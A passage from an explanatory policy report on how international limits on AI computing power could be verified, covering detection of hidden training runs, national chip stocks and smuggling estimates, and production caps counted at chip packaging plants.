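| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a data centre | At least 96% detected within five minutes | At least 27% detected within five minutes, 87% within a day |

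Disguising training also slows it down. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The one that worked best against the simulated meter required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model, at least in small experiments.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than in the laboratory. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. If inspectors took one reading from each of 10 million chips doing permitted work, that rate would produce about 300,000 false alarms. They could make the software less sensitive, but then it would miss more training. Because a run cap allows training below the limit, inspectors who detected training would still have to work out which chips were training the same model, and for how long.

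*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested monitoring software that was trained only on recordings of a chip's current during permitted work and flagged everything else. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Inspectors therefore don't have to predict every disguise. But if the original recordings include some training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they run themselves. The experiment used one small model and left out the disguise that had worked best in earlier studies. A company that serves many models would need far more recordings.

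Power meters are much worse at measuring how much computation took place, because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Suppose the declared work could plausibly take anywhere from 80 to 120 joules, and actually takes 80. The operator could then spend another 40 joules on hidden work, half as much as the declared work, without raising suspicion.

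*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, a theoretical bound, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs faster in some number formats than in the declared one. A schedule designed to hide work from the meter hid at least 41%. With the strictest extra conditions, including re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% of capacity would be enough for 10^24 FLOP in two days or 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days. Combining meters with re-running could therefore slow down an attempt to break a 10^26 FLOP cap in a single data centre, but would do little to enforce a cap of 10^24.

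### Security features on the chip

Some AI chips already have two features that could help. *Secure boot* makes a chip start only with approved software. *Confidential computing* protects data from outsiders while the chip processes it, and lets the chip sign a statement about the program it is running. Baker and colleagues propose combining the two so that chips issue a signed certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model or output. This would give inspectors more complete information than any outside sensor could, while keeping the models and data secret. A limited version of these certificates already exists as open-source software.

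The difficulty is making the chips secure enough to resist a government. Baker and colleagues point out that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technologies. American and Chinese inspectors would also have little reason to trust certificates from chips designed in each other's countries. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on checks built into hardware, with estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

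### A data centre both sides trust

Several of these methods require a place where the operator's secrets can be examined. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would build, maintain and guard together. The operator would bring in the real data, and software would confirm that it matches the earlier hashes, run the agreed checks and release only the results. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the security, with the inspecting side supplying and protecting the machines and the operator supervising their use and controlling everything that leaves the building.

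The facility could be small because it would only re-run samples. But no such data centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Each government would have to bring some of its most valuable models into a facility that its rival had helped build.

### How soon inspectors could start

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, although they point out that giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

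Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals and concluded that the solutions are not yet finalised. They still consider this part of enforcement technically solvable, because inspectors who can't tell what some chips are doing can have them switched off. This safeguard works as long as the chips are in known buildings. But switching chips off turns a cap on training runs into something close to a cap on chip stocks, and ordinary users could lose services that a cap on runs would not have affected.

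In the meantime, governments could use inspectors, cameras, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, none of which needs new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and a project of that size would stay secret only if everyone involved kept quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

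In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at tasks are inference, and they can take up nearly all the computation, as they did for AlphaGo Zero. The share may differ for a language model, but a chip generating practice answers does the same kind of work as one generating answers for customers. If one group of chips generates the attempts and another updates the weights, a meter on the first group would register only inference.

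The 2026 tests provide little reassurance about this. Gargiulo and Kulp found that training is most recognisable by its weight updates, and a chip that only makes attempts never performs any. None of the four detection tests lists reinforcement learning among its types of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the broader possibility that training and inference will become too alike for rules to rely on the distinction.

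Exact re-running wouldn't show whether chips are serving customers or training a model either, because it proves which model produced an answer but not what the answer was for. Inspectors would have to track where the data goes. Answers for customers leave the building, while practice answers used in training go to a program that scores them, and the updated weights must then travel back to the chips that generate the answers. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, far more than ordinary text, so monitoring traffic looks more promising here than measuring power. Requiring operators to declare every job would also help, since any undeclared work would then be a violation, whatever it looked like.

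This problem is especially serious for MIRI's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, because inspectors would have to find as few as 32 H100s among millions of chips doing permitted inference.

### Training spread over many small sites

Inspectors can't watch every university laboratory, so any agreement needs an exemption for small clusters. MIRI would exempt clusters of up to 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would take 730 days at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about five years at 40% utilisation. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.

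These times assume that each cluster works alone. If splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency, 21 such clusters could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. MIRI's draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over any network. Very few internet connections outside data centres are that fast. Joint training over slower connections would still be illegal, but each site would look like an exempt cluster, and an operator whose site was discovered could deny being part of anything larger.

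MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this kind of training, extrapolated from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. In response, MIRI added a second limit, so the exemption now also ends at 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This matters for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. An 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of its speed, so the new limit cuts the number of exempt A100s from 50 to 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

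MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any technician could report it. This argument is convincing for a frontier-scale model, but a run just above MIRI's cap might need only a few dozen sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which have looser exemptions but much higher caps. The table shows how many clusters at the exemption threshold are needed to reach each cap in 90 days, assuming 40% utilisation and no loss from splitting the work.

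| Proposal | Cap on one run | Oversight begins at about | Clusters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 21 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 320 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 100 H100s | 3,200 |

The higher caps are harder to evade by splitting up a run, but they also allow training with a thousand times as much computation. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that training across many sites will soon work almost as well as training in one place, and conclude that inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

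## A limit on a country's total AI computing power

To enforce a stock cap, inspectors need to know how many chips there are, how fast each one is and whose allowance it counts towards. This is easier to establish than how the chips are used. The cap applies whatever work they do, so inspectors don't have to tell training from inference or work out which chips are part of the same training run. But they have to check every building that could hold AI chips.

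### What the total determines

Unlike a cap on training runs, a cap on a country's total computing power limits how many copies of a model the country can run at once. Suppose an AI agent that does a programmer's work takes up a tenth of an H100 chip (an invented figure). A country with 10 million H100-equivalents could run 100 million of these agents at once, and a country with 2 million could run 20 million. Even with the same model, the first country would have five times as many AI programmers.

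A stock cap also limits experiments, most of which a run cap would allow. With a fixed stock, a chip that runs experiments can't serve customers at the same time, so algorithmic progress should slow, though it would not stop.

A cap on a country's stock of AI chips has little effect on the largest training runs at first. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size takes 160,000 H100-equivalents 90 days, and that many chips is less than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the United States froze its stock at roughly its end-of-2025 level, about 14 million H100-equivalents, it would have enough chips for a run more than 80 times as large.

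No single developer has all those chips, but developers could still get more of them under a freeze. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that the leading developers use a minority of the total. If they used a quarter of a frozen stock (again an invented figure), they could quadruple their computing power by outbidding everyone else for the rest. The compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fourfold increase would equal a little under a year of growth at that pace.

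### The cost to ordinary users

Much of the harm would fall on people who were outbid for chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three main uses of chips at the biggest American technology companies: renting them to other firms, supplying the companies' own AI laboratories, and running products such as search and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI can't say which is largest. When demand grows and supply is fixed, prices rise and companies first cut the uses that earn the least per chip, so free chatbots would probably lose chips before advertising did.

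Efficiency gains would offset some of this. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A country with a frozen stock of computing power could therefore provide today's abilities to many more people next year, but it could not also provide everyone with the newest abilities, which often take far more computation per answer.

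Registration and inspection would add a smaller cost. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the chip rules in Plan A, under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their government and accept inspections. The essay compares these rules to American rules on addictive medicines. It guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent and move chipmaking from an average regulatory burden among American industries to the top 5%. These guesses cover only the cost of complying with the rules. A cap low enough to matter would also make chips scarce, which could cost much more.

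### How much computing power exists, and where

At the end of 2025 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that this total has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, and that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports slightly slower growth in sales, with the computing power sold each quarter rising about 2.5× a year since 2024. If either rate holds through 2026, the world will end the year with between 55 and 66 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, equal to a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

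Estimates of national shares depend on what they cover. Going by customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead estimates who owns the chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70% of the world total, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. The Chinese ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

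ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include everything Chinese users can reach:

| Where the computing power comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
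| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computation that China's AI models need and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement lends the estimate some support, but ChinaTalk considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten. One reader pointed to a Chinese official's speech that gave 1.59 million petaFLOP/s for the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit operations, it is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, not far from ChinaTalk's total without the rented chips.

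These differences would matter in a negotiation. A freeze could allow China about 1 million H100-equivalents if it covered only chips that Chinese companies officially own, 1.8 million if China could keep everything inside its borders, and 2.8 million if rented chips counted as well. The date of the freeze matters too. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimated that the US rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China could permit up to a million chips. If China bought them all, its official stock would nearly double.

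### Weighting by speed, memory or both

A cap on the number of chips would reward countries for replacing slow chips with fast ones. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

Epoch AI weights each chip by its maximum rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or in 16-bit arithmetic if the chip doesn't support 8-bit. The second column below is derived from Epoch AI's sales data, and the third divides each chip's maximum power draw by its weight.

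| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 2,700 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 1,300 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 1,100 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 900 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 700 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 570 |

Counting chips by speed can understate their capacity to run finished models. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits on speed, and gave it unusually good memory. ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than an H100 at serving users, since running a finished model depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to 224,000 H100s by speed but may be equivalent to 1.5 million or more for running finished models.

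Manufacturers would probably exploit this gap under a cap on speed. Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which includes memory and the links between chips, suggests that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while total 8-bit speed grew 2.6×. Each unit of speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much work as a year before. A country at its limit could keep adding agents by replacing older chips with chips of the same rated speed but better memory.

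A cap could instead count each chip at its speed weight or its memory weight, whichever is higher. MIRI's exemption for small clusters already works this way. This would be harder to evade, but it would raise the count for China, which owns most of the H20s. A cap could also be measured in electrical power, which inspectors can check from outside a building. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 11% by power, twice its share by speed, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. A cap on power would penalise China for having inefficient chips and would let any country gain speed by buying better ones.

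Rated speed may also differ from real speed. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips fully match their specifications, and a country might under-report a chip's speed. Independent tests would help detect under-reporting. According to Astral Codex Ten, American rules from January 2026 on selling certain chips to China already require chipmakers to have an outside laboratory confirm that the chips are no faster than reported.

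### Old, idle and rented chips

Old chips hardly affect the total while it grows quickly. If the stock grows 3.3× a year, everything sold more than two years ago makes up at most 9% of it. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also says that the last two years of shipments would dominate the total even if chips never wore out. Under a freeze, though, old chips would stay a large part of the stock until their owners replaced them, and each replacement would need checking. Swapping three A100s for one H100 leaves total computing power about the same and saves 500 watts, but only if the A100s leave service, so inspectors would want to watch them being destroyed.

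Chips also break, and outside estimates don't account for this. ChinaTalk adds up purchases without subtracting burnt-out chips. A treaty that relied on purchase records would also count dead chips, and each country would have an incentive to overreport failures to lower its count.

A national limit has to count idle chips, because their owners can switch them on within days. Negotiators would need to decide whether a new chip enters the total when it leaves the factory, crosses the border or is first used. Epoch AI doesn't count chips that manufacturers haven't sold, and says that installing delivered chips can take weeks or months. Sales in 2025 were about 14 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, a rule that counted only chips in use would leave out more than 2 million H100-equivalents if installation took two months.

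When a company in one country rents chips in another, both countries might count the chips, or neither might. Counting chips by location is easiest to check, but a country at its limit could then rent more from a neighbour. Counting them by user would prevent this, but cloud companies would have to disclose their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power went to firms based in China, and none would answer.

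### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards can also do AI work. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from a research group that studies illicit networks, lists a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800 data-centre chips and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, to be used for remote control of a container terminal. An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's rated speed, slightly more than an A800. A count limited to data-centre chips would miss more than 80% of the rated computing power in that tender.

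Gaming cards are poorly suited to training a frontier model. They have little memory and slow connections to each other, so a thousand of them achieve much less than their combined speed suggests. Astral Codex Ten says the largest training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used specialised AI chips. A government could hardly train a frontier model on consumer devices in secret, since Plan A estimates that this would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

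Plan A therefore leaves consumer devices alone at first. If production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, governments could tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. The exemption suits a limit aimed at frontier models better than a stock cap, because gaming cards can run small models, and improving algorithms make small models more useful every year.

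### Tracing chips from the factory to the building

Inspectors can use production records to make a first estimate of how many chips should exist, then compare it with what countries declare. Outsiders can already make rough estimates from public information. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000. Nvidia's sales records would narrow that range a great deal. But records can have the right number of chips and still list the wrong buyer. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy over two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of a chip.

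The next step is to match the chips to owners. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies, and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. That leaves 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Matching chips to buildings is harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to cover 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI did this without any government's cooperation, and a treaty would require owners to register the rest.

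Comparing countries' trade records can reveal possible chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Inspectors can also visit sites and count chips. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, though nobody has proved this. A visit can reveal a large shortfall when there is a reliable purchase record to compare with, but it doesn't reveal where the missing chips went.

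Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A calculation based on chips that left legal supply chains gave 530,000, and one based on the number of dealers in China gave 700,000. Both rely on thin evidence about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of about 25%, with 10% to 80% plausible, based partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. A treaty that made China responsible for counting these chips would change the situation considerably, because selling them is legal there and the government might know where most of them are. However, the government would also have to be willing to declare them.

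### Satellites, electricity and signals from the chips

Hidden data centres get much harder to find as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
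| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite images. In a test, it found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But none of the owners was trying to hide their data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberate concealment could keep even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents from being noticed, although this would be difficult for sites near the top of that range.

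Electricity records can't reliably distinguish AI data centres from other users. AI chips draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts too.

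Chips could also report their location. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold that many H100s and H200s in less than two weeks.

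One way to check a chip's location is to time messages between it and servers at known positions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that this is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too imprecise to tell neighbouring data centres apart. It is usually precise enough for a national cap, because inspectors mainly need to know which country the chip is in. It could fail near borders, such as the one between Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor, where Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power. Nvidia supports signed reports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so older ones would need other checks. A well-resourced government might also be able to fake a chip's position, and the method can't show who is using the chip.

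### What a 1% error allows

Suppose inspectors account for 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, which is far better than anyone outside government can do today. The missing 200,000, running at 40% utilisation, could complete a training run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Missing share of 20 million | H100-equivalents | Possible run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
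| 0.0016% | 325 | 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1% | 200,000 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3.3% | 660,000 | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |

The last row is Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling into China. The range around that estimate spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than six times the missing 1%. The 1.5% row corresponds to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Plan A's agreement starts in 2029, when 1.5% of the world's stock would be many more chips. The plan assumes that governments have about ten years before someone could build up computing power that nobody can track.

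Missing chips are only useful for a large training run if their owner can make them work together. A single site with 200,000 H100s would draw about 200 megawatts, and satellites would almost certainly detect it. An owner who kept every site below 10,000 H100s would have to train across more than 20 sites, which is harder to keep secret.

How much the error matters depends on what the cap is for. If a country with a limit of 10 million H100-equivalents hid another 100,000, it could run 1% more AI agents, which would hardly change the balance with its rival. A country with a limit of 2 million that hid 200,000 would gain 10%, still a modest advantage. But if an agreement relied on the count to prevent a dangerous training run, the same hidden chips would be a serious failure, because no inspector would be watching them. For that purpose, the absolute quantity of hidden chips matters, and each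 year of growth at 3.3× more than triples the quantity that a 1% error represents.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that set national allocations of AI chips. The rule let eighteen allies buy American AI chips without a national limit and blocked almost all sales to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most other countries would each have had an allowance of about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, so India's would have been the same as Iceland's. A government that signed a technology agreement with the United States could have doubled its allowance.

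The rule measured chips in *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about the same whether it works with 16 bits or 8, which removes one ambiguity in counting by speed. But the measure ignores memory, so the H20 would have used very little of a country's allowance.

The framework counted chips exported to a country, not the country's total stock. Chips a country already had or bought from Huawei did not count, and it got no credit for chips it retired. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s were exempt. Large cloud companies could apply for a special status with its own limits. An American company with this status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country with an allowance. The rule therefore counted chips both by location and by owner.

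Because the limits applied to American sellers, the United States did not need the importing countries' consent, but it did need them to have nowhere else to buy. In *Silent Saboteurs* (February 2025), Rhodium Group listed as an untested assumption of American policy that the United States could use its dominance in AI to set conditions on other countries' access to computing power. The Trump administration abandoned the framework on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the framework would have burdened American firms and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

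## A limit on how many AI chips are made each year

A production cap applies before chips are sold, so inspectors would work in a small number of factories instead of searching whole countries for data centres. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, lists an annual limit on chip production among the ways governments could slow AI development. A cap's value depends on whether inspectors can count chips as they move through the factories, and on how much new chips matter compared with those already in use.

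### From lithography machine to finished chip

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides chipmaking into design, fabrication and packaging. American companies design most AI chips, but only fabrication and packaging produce something inspectors could count.

Fabrication starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which can weigh 165 tons each. The factory cuts the finished wafer into *logic dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips.

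An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which supplies data to the logic dies fast enough that they don't sit idle. HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC mounts the logic dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called *advanced packaging*. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, combines two logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. The finished chips then go into servers.

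Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's output at each step went to the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) in 2025:

| Step | Who controls it | Share used by the four designers | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | No estimate | How much factories could make in later years |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC, about 90% | About 12% | The number of AI dies, after separating them from phone and PC dies |
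| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | The most chips with HBM that anyone could finish |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | The number of finished AI chips of each model |

Lithography machines would be easy to count because they are huge and there are few of them. But each machine works for years and can print phone chips as well as AI chips, so the number of machines is a poor measure of how many AI chips a factory made in a given year.

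Inspectors would have more trouble with logic wafers. TSMC and its few competitors made between 3.2 and 3.5 million advanced logic wafers for chips finished in 2025, most of them for products other than AI chips. Even if inspectors knew the number of dies, they wouldn't know who would end up with them. Huawei, for example, bought dies through shell companies. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimates that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million AI dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, while the Institute for Progress estimated over two million.

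### Counting at the packaging plant

Packaging looks like the best step for the main count. It is the first step that produces a whole AI chip, and inspectors can look up each model's speed to convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents. The volume is also smaller, at around 600,000 wafers for 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI had to rely on industry analysts, but a treaty could require the company to disclose its records.

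Inspectors could then check the count against the other steps. A million Blackwell chips need two million logic dies and eight million stacks of HBM. If the memory makers had shipped nine million stacks for them, someone would have to account for the extra million, which would be enough for 125,000 more chips. Dies and memory stacks are often faulty, which would explain some of the gap, so inspectors would want to see the scrap before anyone destroyed it.

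A small allowance for scrap could hide a large number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. An unexplained loss of 5% of that output would be more than a million H100-equivalents, over seven times what a training run the size of Grok 4's needs.

How quickly a cap takes effect also depends on which production step it limits. TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packages the chip about 8 weeks before. If a ban applied only to new wafers, Nvidia could still finish the chips already in progress, about 7 million H100-equivalents at its average rate for 2026. If the ban also stopped chips from entering packaging, that number would halve.

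Counting HBM alone would be simpler, because three companies make nearly all of it and almost all of it goes into AI chips, but it would miss AI chips that use other memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, probably uses a cheaper, slower type similar to that in phones. Huawei designed the chip for the first stage of answering a request, in which the model reads the user's text, because that stage depends less on fast memory. A cap that defined AI chips by their HBM would encourage other companies to copy the 950PR, so the definition would also have to cover arithmetic speed.

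Manufacturers could also stockpile parts before a cap took effect. Chinese companies collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls cut off the supply in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. A treaty would take much longer to negotiate than an export rule takes to write, leaving more time to stockpile, so inspectors would need to count stored dies and memory on the first day of the cap.

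### How much the factories make

At the recent growth rate of 2.5× a year, the computing power sold each quarter doubles roughly every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that growth was about 6× a year in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may still be slowing, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips.

Better chips account for much of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will produce 5.9 million in 2026, an increase of only about 30%. The average Nvidia chip in 2026 has almost as much computing power as four H100s. A production cap would therefore need to count H100-equivalents instead of chips, as a stock cap would.

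China's output is much smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in both estimates. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about a seventh of the computing power.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ much more. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption, and Epoch AI later adopted the same number as its central estimate. The disagreement doesn't change the comparison with Nvidia much, since even with 800,000 chips, McGuire put Huawei at only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. But it would matter a lot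 in negotiations that based China's allowance on its past production.

### China's memory bottleneck

Logic dies are not what holds Huawei back at present. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000 a month for its AI chips. The shortage is in memory. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 breaks down as follows:

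| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, which Chinese factories can supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Inspectors who checked only China's HBM factories would see the memory for just 16% of Huawei's chips. They would also need access to its packaging plants and its stores of imported parts.

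At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company struggled to meet demand even within China, according to *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet SETN. Huawei also cut the number of chips in the system it plans to build from 15,488 to 4,096. Experts blamed limited production capacity and a lack of HBM.

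Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its output of memory bandwidth would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it with in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its computing output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's.

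For the next few years, then, a production cap would mostly restrain companies that buy from TSMC. China could agree to a generous limit on its own output and never reach it. That may change, because CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is expanding quickly. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with about 14 million sold worldwide in 2025.

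### Existing chips keep working

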